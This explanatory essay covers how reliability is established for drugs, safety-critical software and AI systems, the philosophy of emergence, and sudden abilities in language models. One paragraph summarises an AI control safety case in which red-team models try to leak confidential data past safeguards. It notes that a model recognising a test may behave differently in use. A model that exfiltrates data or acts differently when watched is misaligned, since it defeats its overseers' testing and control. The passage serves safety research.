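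It can also be unclear which rate of success matters. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is right 98 per cent of the time and never finds a case. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises a related problem for hospitals that want to follow whichever is more reliable, the doctor or the program. Reliability can be assessed at several levels, and which of the two is more reliable may depend on the level. A program might be more reliable than doctors across all patients but less reliable with children. The record alone does not determine which comparison should guide a particular child's treatment.

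### Medicines of unknown mechanism

Doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. William Morton gave ether to a surgical patient before an audience in Boston in 1846, and surgeons in Europe were using it within months. Researchers still disagree about how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania, and controlled trials later confirmed that it worked. Psychiatrists still do not agree on why.

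A randomised trial can test whether a drug works without explaining how it works. Researchers assign patients to the drug or to a comparison treatment by chance, so the two groups should differ only in their treatment and in luck. If many more patients recover in one group, the drug is probably the cause. Doctors can also control a drug's effects without knowing its mechanism. An anaesthetist watches the patient's breathing and blood pressure and adjusts the dose. The harmful dose of lithium is not far above the useful one, so doctors measure its level in the blood.

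Thalidomide shows the limits of such evidence. The company Grünenthal sold it as a sedative in West Germany from 1957, and it seemed very safe because adults survived large overdoses. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women, although nobody had adequately tested it in pregnancy. About 10,000 children were born with severe malformations before the company withdrew the drug in 1961. The observations about overdoses were correct, but they did not show whether the drug was safe for embryos. Researchers did not identify cereblon, the protein through which the drug does much of this damage, until 2010.

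### How much testing is enough

Even when the tests represent future use perfectly, their number limits how rare a failure they can rule out. Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is

P(no failure in n hours) = e^(−λn).

If the system has run for n hours without a failure, engineers can calculate the highest λ that would still give such a run a 5 per cent chance, the usual threshold. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3.0, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The same rule applies to clinical trials. If none of 3,000 people in a trial has a certain side effect, the researchers can be fairly confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, but they cannot exclude a rate of one in 10,000.

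Some industries need far lower failure rates. Critical equipment in airliners, for example, is commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To support that figure by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for a single copy. A million copies in use would accumulate those hours in 125 days.

Running many copies of a program provides evidence of its reliability faster only under certain conditions. Identical copies give the same answer to the same input, so a million copies in similar situations may provide little more evidence than one. The copies must be used in situations as varied as those for which engineers want to predict reliability, and users must notice and report failures. The program must also stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability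 for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. Above all, a million people have to rely on the system before anyone has enough evidence to justify relying on it.

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued against relying on testing alone in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to one failure in ten billion hours. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and they thought manufacturers could seldom afford to test more than ten.

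Littlewood and Strigini then considered whether engineers could save time by watching a program improve as they removed its bugs. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but the last of the 23 bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. Faults that rarely cause failures take longer to find, so each improvement takes longer than the one before. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

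Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different route. They use Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a degree of belief and revises it in the light of evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, then, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about one in 1,000. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first see a billion. One who starts out confident needs less testing, but also needs other grounds for that confidence. A manufacturer's past successes are not sufficient grounds. By the formula they use, a method that has produced ten sufficiently reliable products in ten attempts still has a one-in-twelve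 chance of failing on the next.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that their conclusion still held after twenty years. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate very long periods of use, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulated conditions were right and whether the program that checked each answer could be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini had set no fixed limit on what anyone can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the amount of evidence engineers can collect differs from system to system. They complained that other writers had credited them with such a limit.

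Regulators have dealt with the gap in several ways. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini discussed in 1993 recommended good working practices rather than a numerical requirement for software errors, because no method of estimating them was good enough. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, though *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that it also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by such testing. British nuclear guidelines never allowed designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers who needed greater reliability had to add separate safety mechanisms. By the rule above, about 30,000 successful demands support that figure, which is a feasible number of tests for many systems.

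### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

Engineers who know how a system works can draw conclusions about conditions they have not tested. If a bridge carries 100 tonnes without damage, they can infer that it will carry 50 and don't need to test lighter loads separately, because they know how load causes stress and how stress causes failure. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually allows no such inference. A program can handle two inputs correctly and fail on one between them, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress.

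Aspirin shows why it helps to know how a drug works. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and in 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane found that it stops the body from making substances called prostaglandins. Later work showed that aspirin permanently disables an enzyme in blood platelets, the cell fragments that form clots. Platelets cannot replace the enzyme, so a small daily dose is enough to reduce clotting. Ibuprofen occupies the same site on the enzyme for a few hours, so a person who takes it shortly before aspirin may lose aspirin's protection against clots. A trial of aspirin alone, however large, could not have revealed this interaction.

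Such knowledge affects the failure rate that engineers can claim for backup systems. Suppose three computers perform the same calculation and the aircraft follows the majority. If each fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail together is about three in a trillion. Engineers can then claim a failure rate too low to test directly. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for physical breakdowns when the computers have separate housings and power supplies, because engineers know what makes such parts break.

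The same reasoning fails for mistakes in software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Testing may not reveal the dependence. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers who tested them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure, and might then claim a reliability several hundred times better than the true one.

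Partial knowledge of mechanism can help too. If a hospital discovers that its network relies on the space above the shoulders, it can predict that the network will do badly when radiographers position patients differently, and test for that, even though it still cannot follow the network's calculations.

Mechanistic knowledge also has limits. A mathematical proof that a program is correct applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. A biologist's account of how a drug works may also be wrong, which is why regulators demand trials even when the mechanism seems clear. Testing can reveal such mistakes, and understanding a system can help people notice which tests they have left out.

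### Safety cases

Engineers bring the two kinds of evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. The writer divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each, so that a critic can find the weakest. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain have to produce safety cases, and AI researchers have begun to adapt them for AI systems.

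*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) examines a hypothetical language model that carries out tasks inside an AI company and might leak confidential data. The main evidence is a test in which a red team, playing the attacker, builds models to steal data in a simulated workplace, and the company checks whether its safeguards stop them. The test supports the conclusion only if three further claims hold: that the red team has brought out the model's full ability to steal data, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use, and that the company's forecast from the test is conservative. The inference is weaker if the system can recognise a test, because it may then behave differently in use.

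The red team looks for the worst case, whereas the statistical tests of aircraft software sample ordinary use. The red team can therefore expose a dangerous behaviour that would take centuries to appear by chance. But if it finds nothing, the company has to judge whether the red team was good enough, and the 3/n rule cannot help with that judgement.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a good development record followed by a long run without failure justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, asks what regulators and insurers should conclude when costly analyses that find accidents extremely improbable are "so often wrong". Even a one-in-1,000 chance that an analysis rests on a serious mistake matters far more than the one-in-a-billion accident probability it produces.

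## Emergence: whether the whole can be explained from its parts

Emergence is a relation between a whole and its parts, whereas opacity depends on what a person knows about a process. Some philosophers believe that emergence could rule out an explanation of the whole even for someone who knew everything about the parts. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) describes emergent phenomena as produced by underlying processes yet somehow autonomous from them. A tornado, for example, consists only of air and water, but its path and shape seem to depend little on any particular molecule. Philosophers distinguish strong from weak emergence by how much of this autonomy they take to be real.

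### Strong emergence, weak emergence and surprise

In a widely used definition from 2006, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the laws of physics and the exact distribution of particles and fields throughout space and time (quoted in *Two concepts of emergence*, 2020). If such phenomena exist, scientists need new fundamental laws to explain them. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case.

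Weak emergence needs no new laws. Bedau calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if the only way to derive it from the rule governing the parts and from outside conditions, such as the starting state, is to simulate the system by applying the rule step by step. His main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives only if two or three were.

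Some starting patterns can be predicted without simulation. A square of four living cells never changes. A "glider" of five cells regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so an undisturbed glider will have moved 250,000 cells after a million steps. The "R pentomino" also has five cells, but it throws out debris in all directions, and Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows for ever except to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, leaving stationary and blinking patterns and a few escaping gliders.

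Bedau insists that his definition does not depend on human limits. Even a being that could calculate far faster than any human would have to run the simulation, though it would finish sooner. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the philosopher Jessica Wilson's objection that a definition based on what someone can derive describes only our knowledge. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological*, supports the objective reading because whether a shorter calculation could replace a simulation does not depend on anyone's cognitive abilities.

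Surprise, by contrast, depends on the observer. Chalmers defines weak emergence more loosely than Bedau does, as a high-level phenomenon that is unexpected given the low-level principles, but expectations change. Holme (2023) writes in *A better way of thinking about emergence* that, having seen computer models of flocking birds, he would now be surprised if a similar model did not flock. The fate of the R pentomino no longer surprises people who know the game, but it is still weakly emergent by Bedau's definition if no shortcut exists. AI researchers use "emergent" in another sense, for abilities that appear suddenly as language models grow.

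### Reduction without reconstruction

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) held that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that knowing those laws would enable someone to reconstruct the world from them. He argued that scale and complexity prevent this. He rejected the idea that psychology is applied biology or that biology is applied chemistry, because new properties appear at each level, from particles through molecules and cells to societies, and scientists have to find new concepts for them.

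He began with ammonia, a pyramid with one nitrogen atom above three hydrogen atoms. The laws of physics do not favour either side of the hydrogen triangle, and the nitrogen passes through it and back about 30 billion times a second. A similar molecule with phosphorus in place of nitrogen is twice as heavy and turns inside out at a tenth of that frequency. If fluorine also replaces the hydrogen, the molecule is heavier still, and nobody had seen it turn inside out at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms. Living things make it in only one of two mirror-image forms, and it never changes into the other. The large molecule therefore lacks a symmetry that the laws have, which physicists call broken symmetry. The same laws apply to all these molecules, but a physicist who knew only the laws would hardly have thought to look for broken symmetry.

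Anderson's most striking case is superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some metals at low temperatures. Physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed for 30 years before they explained it. The delay is good evidence that knowing the laws of the parts does not reveal what the whole will do. But the explanation they eventually found used those same laws. Anderson expected synthesis, working upwards from the parts, to be "all but impossible" in truly complex cases, while analysis, working downwards from an observed whole, could be fruitful. His example was Brian Josephson, who probably needed an understanding of broken symmetry in superconductors to discover a new effect in them, which is now the basis of very precise measuring instruments. Under Anderson's thesis, people can therefore explain a behaviour from its parts after they have observed it, but are limited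 in what they can foresee from the parts.

### The argument from strong emergence

A strongly emergent behaviour could not be explained from the system's parts, even in principle. To conclude from this that a complex system is beyond understanding, one would have to show both that strong emergence occurs and that nothing can be explained except from its parts.

The cosmologist George Ellis defends something close to strong emergence. His *Physics and the Real World* (2005) argues that physics gives a causally incomplete account of the world because higher levels act on lower ones. For example, when a person decides to move her arm, her intention directs the movements of many millions of electrons and protons. A visitor from space who knew all of physics would still be puzzled to see some chess pieces move only diagonally. Nobody could predict from biochemistry alone that a polar bear has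 genes for white fur, because the bear's surroundings favoured those genes.

Most of these examples do not require strong emergence. A calculation from the bear's biochemistry fails because it leaves out the snow. Chalmers's test allows the calculation to include every particle, and therefore the snow, the chess players and the history of the game. Ellis replies that it is absurd to suppose that random fluctuations in the early universe made the Mona Lisa inevitable, and that quantum uncertainty and chaos would prevent anyone from predicting it. He may be right about prediction, but unpredictability does not require strong emergence either. Nobody can predict when a single radioactive atom will decay, and the atom isn't an organised whole with powers of its own. Ellis also says that nobody can prove that all causal power lies at the lowest level. His own view has no better experimental support,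 since nobody has observed particles in a brain departing from the laws they obey elsewhere.

There are few accepted cases of strong emergence. Bedau finds it logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic", and complains that its defenders kept citing the same old papers, by Michael Polanyi on embryonic cells and Roger Sperry on consciousness. Some earlier candidates now have ordinary explanations. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad used chemical compounds as examples of wholes whose properties nobody could deduce from their elements in isolation. Two years later, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum theory to calculate how two hydrogen atoms bond. Consciousness may turn out to be different, but a disputed case about experience is no reason to think that the behaviour of cells, markets or computers is strongly emergent.

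A system that could not be explained from its parts could still be explained in other ways. Chalmers concludes that scientists would need further laws, and those laws would explain the phenomenon. Ellis gives several explanations of why an aircraft flies: the air presses harder on the underside of the wing than on the top, a trained pilot is following a timetable, and engineers designed the aircraft to fly. He says all of them are true at once. Even if he is right that the last one does not reduce to physics, it is still a useful explanation.

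### The argument from weak emergence

Many more systems are plausible cases of weak emergence. Bedau thinks it is rampant in all complex systems, with chaos as only one of its sources. The corresponding argument runs as follows:

1. Much of a complex system's behaviour is weakly emergent, so only a simulation can derive it.
2. A simulation goes through everything the system does and is no shorter than the process itself.
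3. An explanation must be shorter than the process it explains.
4. Therefore nobody can explain that behaviour.

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram supplied the best-known support for the first two premises. He calls a system computationally irreducible if nobody can find its state after, say, a million steps with much less work than running it that long. He suggested that such systems are common in nature and that this is why scientists have trouble with complex ones. He based this on a broader conjecture, the Principle of Computational Equivalence (quoted in a student paper by Coleman), that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated when viewed as computations. If so, a scientist's computer has no general advantage over the process it is meant to predict.

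Wolfram developed these ideas using elementary cellular automata, which are simpler than the Game of Life. An elementary automaton is a row of cells, each white (0) or black (1). At every step, each cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new colour to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered each rule by writing its eight new colours in order, from the one for 111 down to the one for 000, and reading the result as a binary number.

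Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours was black. Starting from one black cell, the row has exactly two black cells after 1,024 steps, 1,024 places to the left and right of the start. A short formula gives this result without simulation. Rule 30 looks no more complicated, but from the same start it produces a largely random-looking pattern. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) calls it "almost certainly" irreducible, though the right-hand side of the pattern has a regular, nested structure.

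The "almost" is there because irreducibility is hard to prove. When Israeli and Goldenfeld studied the 256 rules, they knew of a proof for only one, rule 110. Matthew Cook had shown that rule 110 can carry out any computation, given the right starting row. A general method for predicting how its patterns end could therefore also determine whether any computer program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for all programs.

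### Coarse-graining an automaton

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld accepted that some automata are irreducible but questioned what follows. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, pointed out that Wolfram's argument assumes a demand for perfect detail, while physicists usually want only large-scale or statistical information. They tested whether automata have such a coarse description. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single coarse cell according to a fixed scheme P. Then they looked for a rule B that would govern the coarse cells by itself. If A is the original rule and x is any starting row, the requirement is

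P(A applied N times to x) = B applied once to P(x).

Running the full automaton and then blurring its final state must give exactly the same result as blurring the initial state and then running the coarse automaton.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's example of rule 146 is small enough to check by hand. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if it and its two neighbours were 111, 100 or 001 (1 is black, 0 is white), and otherwise becomes white. The rule produces complex, seemingly random patterns. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each block of three cells with one coarse cell, which is black only if all three are black. The table shows how a row of 15 cells changes, with white cells beyond both ends.

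| Step | Rule 146, in blocks of three | Coarse version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 111 111 111 011 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 011 011 111 110 000 | |
| 2 | 000 001 111 101 001 | |
| 3 | 000 010 111 000 110 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

The coarse cells follow rule 128, in which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. This always works because, as checking the permitted patterns shows, three black cells in a row can arise under rule 146 only from five black cells in a row. Those five can come only from seven, and the seven only from nine. A block of three is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and the blocks on either side were black at the start. Blocks of two would not work this way, because the four cells 1001 produce a black pair in the middle although neither of the original pairs, 10 and 01, was entirely black.

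A run of black cells loses one cell at each end per step, so a run of 1,001 shrinks to a single cell after 500 steps, whatever surrounds it. A few lines of reasoning from the rule for the parts explain this large-scale behaviour without a simulation.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their variants that swap left with right or black with white. They did not know whether these rules resist coarse-graining in principle or whether their computers were too slow to search large enough blocks. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later searched for coarse versions that were also elementary rules, using blocks of up to seven cells. Their algorithm ran on a laptop, whereas the older method would have taken about 10²⁷ years even at a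 thousand attempts a second. They found 56 new pairs of a rule and a coarse version, all with blocks of five or six cells. They found no coarse version of any of the 16 exceptions and left open whether one exists.

### What the coarse versions leave out

The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because some coarse versions keep very little information about the original. Rule 110 is the clearest example. It never produces the sequence 01010, which can occur only in the starting row. If a coarse cell records only whether its block of five is 01010, every coarse cell is white from the first coarse step onwards. This coarse version of an irreducible automaton is perfectly predictable, but *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006) calls it trivial. The paper also reports versions of rule 110 that keep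 nearly everything. One uses blocks of six cells and merges just two of the 64 possible blocks, so it is almost as complicated as the original.

They describe two kinds of loss. Some of the lost details are irrelevant even to the original automaton, since the effects of changing them die out within a few steps. Others are relevant. In rule 146, changing a detail too small for the coarse version to register can alter the fine pattern without limit in space and time, yet leave the coarse cells exactly the same. Only the loss of relevant details can turn a complex automaton into a simple one, and that loss can be large. If the row starts at random, one coarse cell in eight is black, but after the first coarse step only one in 512 is. The coarse version of rule 146 soon has little left to describe, while the fine pattern continues.

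Other coarse versions keep the information an observer would want. Rule 184 is a simple model of a one-lane road, in which a car (a black cell) moves one place to the right if that place is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and kept only the number of cars in each pair. The resulting automaton has three states, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam. They also coarse-grained a 14-state automaton that can simulate every other automaton. Its designers had left part of the rule unspecified, and one way of completing it allows a coarse version that tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the rest.

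Israeli and Goldenfeld think that almost every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale. A rule for large blocks has an enormous table of outputs, but the small original rule generates all of them, so the table has a lot of regularity. Their experiments with thousands of random rules support this, but they did not prove it, and one of the two experiments counted trivial versions like the one for rule 110.

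These results refute the argument from weak emergence as a general claim. Some of a system's large-scale behaviour may be reducible even if its exact state is not. *Prediction* (2010) makes the same point about a gas, and Bedau himself warns that a simulation can hide a simpler explanation at the higher level. But the results do not guarantee that a given system has an informative coarse description, or that anyone can derive one from the parts. In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, Schmickl (2022) found that simple large-scale models of the Game of Life easily predict its emergent properties once fitted to simulation data, while a model he built from the rule for single cells failed. He takes this as a sign of strong emergence. But the rule determines everything that happens in the game, so his finding is better evidence for Anderson's view that people often have to observe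 the whole before they can find its laws.

The premise that an explanation must be shorter than the process it explains is also doubtful. Holme says that computer models of starlings include everything from the behaviour of each bird to the motion of the flock, and asks what more an explanation could need. It is reasonable to also want to know which features of the model matter. Beisbart's super-scientist Susan had every step of her simulation and still lacked this kind of knowledge. But a researcher can gain it by changing one of the birds' rules and running the model again to see whether the flock breaks up. She can learn what the flock depends on this way without a formula for its path.

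### Whether the word explains anything

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to how people use the word "emergence". He notes that the usual definition, high-level behaviour that arises from many interacting low-level elements, fits everything larger than a quark. Calling a market crash emergent therefore explains no more than saying it is not a quark. He accepts "emerges from" when a specific model follows, as in the statement that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics, but he rejects "intelligence is emergent" as an explanation because learning this allows no new predictions about minds. He suggests replacing "emergent" with "magical" and checking whether the sentence conveys any less.

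*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* answers that calling a property "emergent" means that the whole has it but the parts do not have it in any degree. Mass is not emergent, because atoms have it too. The reply compares "emergent" with "recursive", which describes a procedure that applies itself to smaller versions of the same problem. Nobody can write a sorting program just from knowing that it is recursive, but the information narrows the search. A commenter objected that, by this definition, a house's fitness to live in and a brain's weighing more than a kilogram are both emergent. Huneman likewise complains that definitions in terms of wholes and parts make many ordinary properties emergent. Another commenter thought the ordinary cases useful, giving the example of a computer's ability to run Windows. That ability depends on how the components fit together, so a better processor makes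 things worse if it has the wrong socket.

*Emergence Spirals*, a response written 18 years after Yudkowsky's essay, concedes that the word "emergence" does not explain what a thing is, but maintains that it connects the thing with a recognisable structure. Eyes evolved independently more than 20 times from different components, and a biologist who looked only at the components would miss what eyes have in common. Holme would keep the word for explanations that account for a large-scale phenomenon by a lower level, just as causal explanations account for one event by another at the same level. Others use it to mark a behaviour of the whole as an open research question.

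These replies defend "emergent" as a description, and Yudkowsky attacked it as an explanation, so both sides can be right. His criticism applies equally to people who say that nobody can understand a system because its behaviour is emergent, since they too have said nothing specific about the system. They need to show which derivation of the behaviour from the parts fails, and whether it fails for every description or only for the most detailed one.

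### Building things with emergent properties

People routinely make things with properties that no part has. Two loose blades cut paper poorly, but on a pivot they slide past each other and shear it, and the designer of a pair of scissors knows exactly why. Copper and tin are both soft, but a mixture of about nine parts copper to one part tin is much harder. Smiths were making bronze about 5,000 years ago, long before anyone could explain its hardness. In 1934, physicists proposed that metals bend because defects called dislocations move through their layers of atoms. Tin atoms are larger than copper atoms and obstruct these defects, which makes bronze harder.

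In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered ceramics that superconduct at much higher temperatures than the metals Anderson wrote about. As Anderson would have expected, they found them by experiment rather than by calculation from the fundamental laws. Physicists still have not agreed on an explanation, but manufacturers sell wire made from ceramics of this kind.

Rules, like materials, can produce emergent properties. If traffic lights stand 500 metres apart on a road where cars travel at 50 kilometres an hour, engineers can set each light to turn green 36 seconds after the one before, so that a group of cars meets green lights all the way along. No single car or light has this "green wave" property, but engineers can work out the timing that produces it by dividing the distance between lights by the cars' speed.

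Engineers can build reliable devices even in a medium where most behaviour is weakly emergent. Conway proved that streams of gliders in the Game of Life can act as logic gates and so make up a computer. In 2000 Paul Rendell built a working version of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, out of such patterns. He used components whose behaviour was already known, such as "guns" that fire gliders at regular intervals and "eaters" that absorb them, and arranged them to meet only as he intended, so he did not need to predict what an arbitrary pattern would do. Engineers designing a system can choose predictable parts and arrangements in this way, but biologists studying a cell have to take the arrangement as they find it.

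Emergence makes assurance harder because a system can have a fault that none of its parts has. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program reported the thrust of its engines in pound-force seconds and another read the numbers as newton-seconds. Each program did its arithmetic correctly, so testing that arithmetic alone would not have revealed the error. Engineers could easily explain the error once they compared the units.

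## Abilities that appear suddenly in large language models

Engineers train a large language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. Models trained this way turned out to be able to do arithmetic and answer exam questions, although nobody had programmed these abilities. If emergence prevents people from predicting what a built system will do, language models are a good place to look for the effect.

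### The claim of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the performance of small models. They collected dozens of examples, measuring scale mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On a test of simple sums, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, until one with 13 billion weights did clearly better. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, but some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

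Another example, the Word in Context test, shows that flat scores can mislead researchers about what larger models will do. The test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion weights, and its makers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion weights, without the changes GPT-3's makers had proposed.

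Wei and colleagues thought that the scale at which an ability appears could vary, since better data or training could lower the threshold. They also noted that the scoring method might partly explain why abilities seem to appear suddenly. On six of their tasks, the probability that small models assigned to the right answer rose with model size, even while their scores stayed near chance.

### How scoring can produce a jump

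Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the metric, the rule by which researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the scorer gives credit only if all of them are right. If the errors are independent, then

probability that the whole answer is right = p^L.

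For an answer of ten tokens, this gives the following results.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

If an answer counts as correct only when all ten of its tokens are correct, a model that improves substantially, from 0.5 to 0.8 accuracy per token, still fails on almost nine answers in ten. A smaller improvement, from 0.8 to 0.99, makes it usually succeed. The number of wrong tokens, by contrast, falls in proportion to the per-token error rate. A short test makes the jump look sharper. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 has a 91 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, but would get about ten right on 10,000.

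Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not really independent, so they tested the idea on GPT-3 models. When they required every digit of a four- or five-digit answer to be right, accuracy jumped with scale. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the abilities that others had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full credit if the model rates the right option most probable and none otherwise. They then produced jumps on purpose in image-recognition networks. These networks improve smoothly with size, but they seem to gain an ability suddenly if they get credit only for classifying a whole set of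 images correctly.

The formula makes a popular example look much less sudden. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, report accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 per cent on three-digit addition for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion weights. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the accuracies per digit are about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. This is still a large improvement, but the smallest model already did better than the 10 per cent expected from random digits.

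The jump in whole-answer accuracy still matters in practice, because one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. But someone who knows how accuracy per token grows with scale can calculate roughly when whole answers will become reliable. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

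In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on MMLU and a similar benchmark, C-Eval. Instead of scoring answers as right or wrong, they used the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. Under every measure, performance began to improve only when the training loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, had fallen below a certain value. Performance may improve gradually from that threshold rather than jump suddenly. Knowing the threshold in advance would help forecasters, but researchers find it by studying models that have already passed it.

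Stronger evidence comes from training the same network repeatedly from different random starting weights. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that networks trained on addition fell into separate clusters of good and bad performers, even under a continuous measure. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of small language models with copies saved throughout training. They used ten random starts for each model size, from 14 to 410 million weights. In one task, the model reads a sequence, then reads it again without the last item, which it has to supply. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all the models with 160 or 410 million weights did, but at different times. The probability of the right item stayed very low and then rose sharply between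 one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. A probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so a pass-or-fail scoring rule can't explain this jump.

Baherwani and colleagues explained the jump in terms of the network's parts. A language model contains components called attention heads, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. When the ability appeared, several heads shifted from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on particular tokens, such as the previous one or the one to copy. The researchers imposed these new attention patterns on the copy of the model saved just before the jump, and the copy recovered most of the missing performance. Nobody had known when the jump would come, but researchers could explain it afterwards, much as physicists explained superconductivity only after observing it.

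Larger models learned the patterns earlier and more often. Luck can therefore affect the size at which an ability seems to appear if researchers train only one model of each size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them.

### What "emergent" means here

Havlík thinks the dispute over the shape of these curves misses what makes the abilities emergent. If engineers had only ever built large models, they would never have seen a model without these abilities, and the definition from 2022 would not apply, even though the abilities would have arisen in the same way. He also mentions "grokking", in which a network of fixed size first memorises its training examples and then, long afterwards, suddenly succeeds on new ones. If an ability can appear suddenly without a change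 in scale, scale cannot be the only cause of sudden abilities.

He himself argues that an ability such as recognising cats belongs to the whole network, and that nobody can derive the ability analytically from the behaviour of the neurons, or their behaviour from the ability. Researchers have to train the network to find out whether the ability appears. He compares this with weak emergence in cellular automata and with natural systems in physics, chemistry and biology. He uses it to explain "creation without understanding", in which engineers can set up the conditions for an ability to arise without being able to derive it.

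The comparison with weak emergence is plausible, although Havlík does not prove there is no shortcut. He goes further and denies that a mechanistic explanation could, even in principle, account for how a network generalises. He assumes that such an explanation would have to deduce the ability from the activity of every neuron. Baherwani and colleagues explained a simple ability with a few attention heads, so an explanation can sometimes work at a coarser level.

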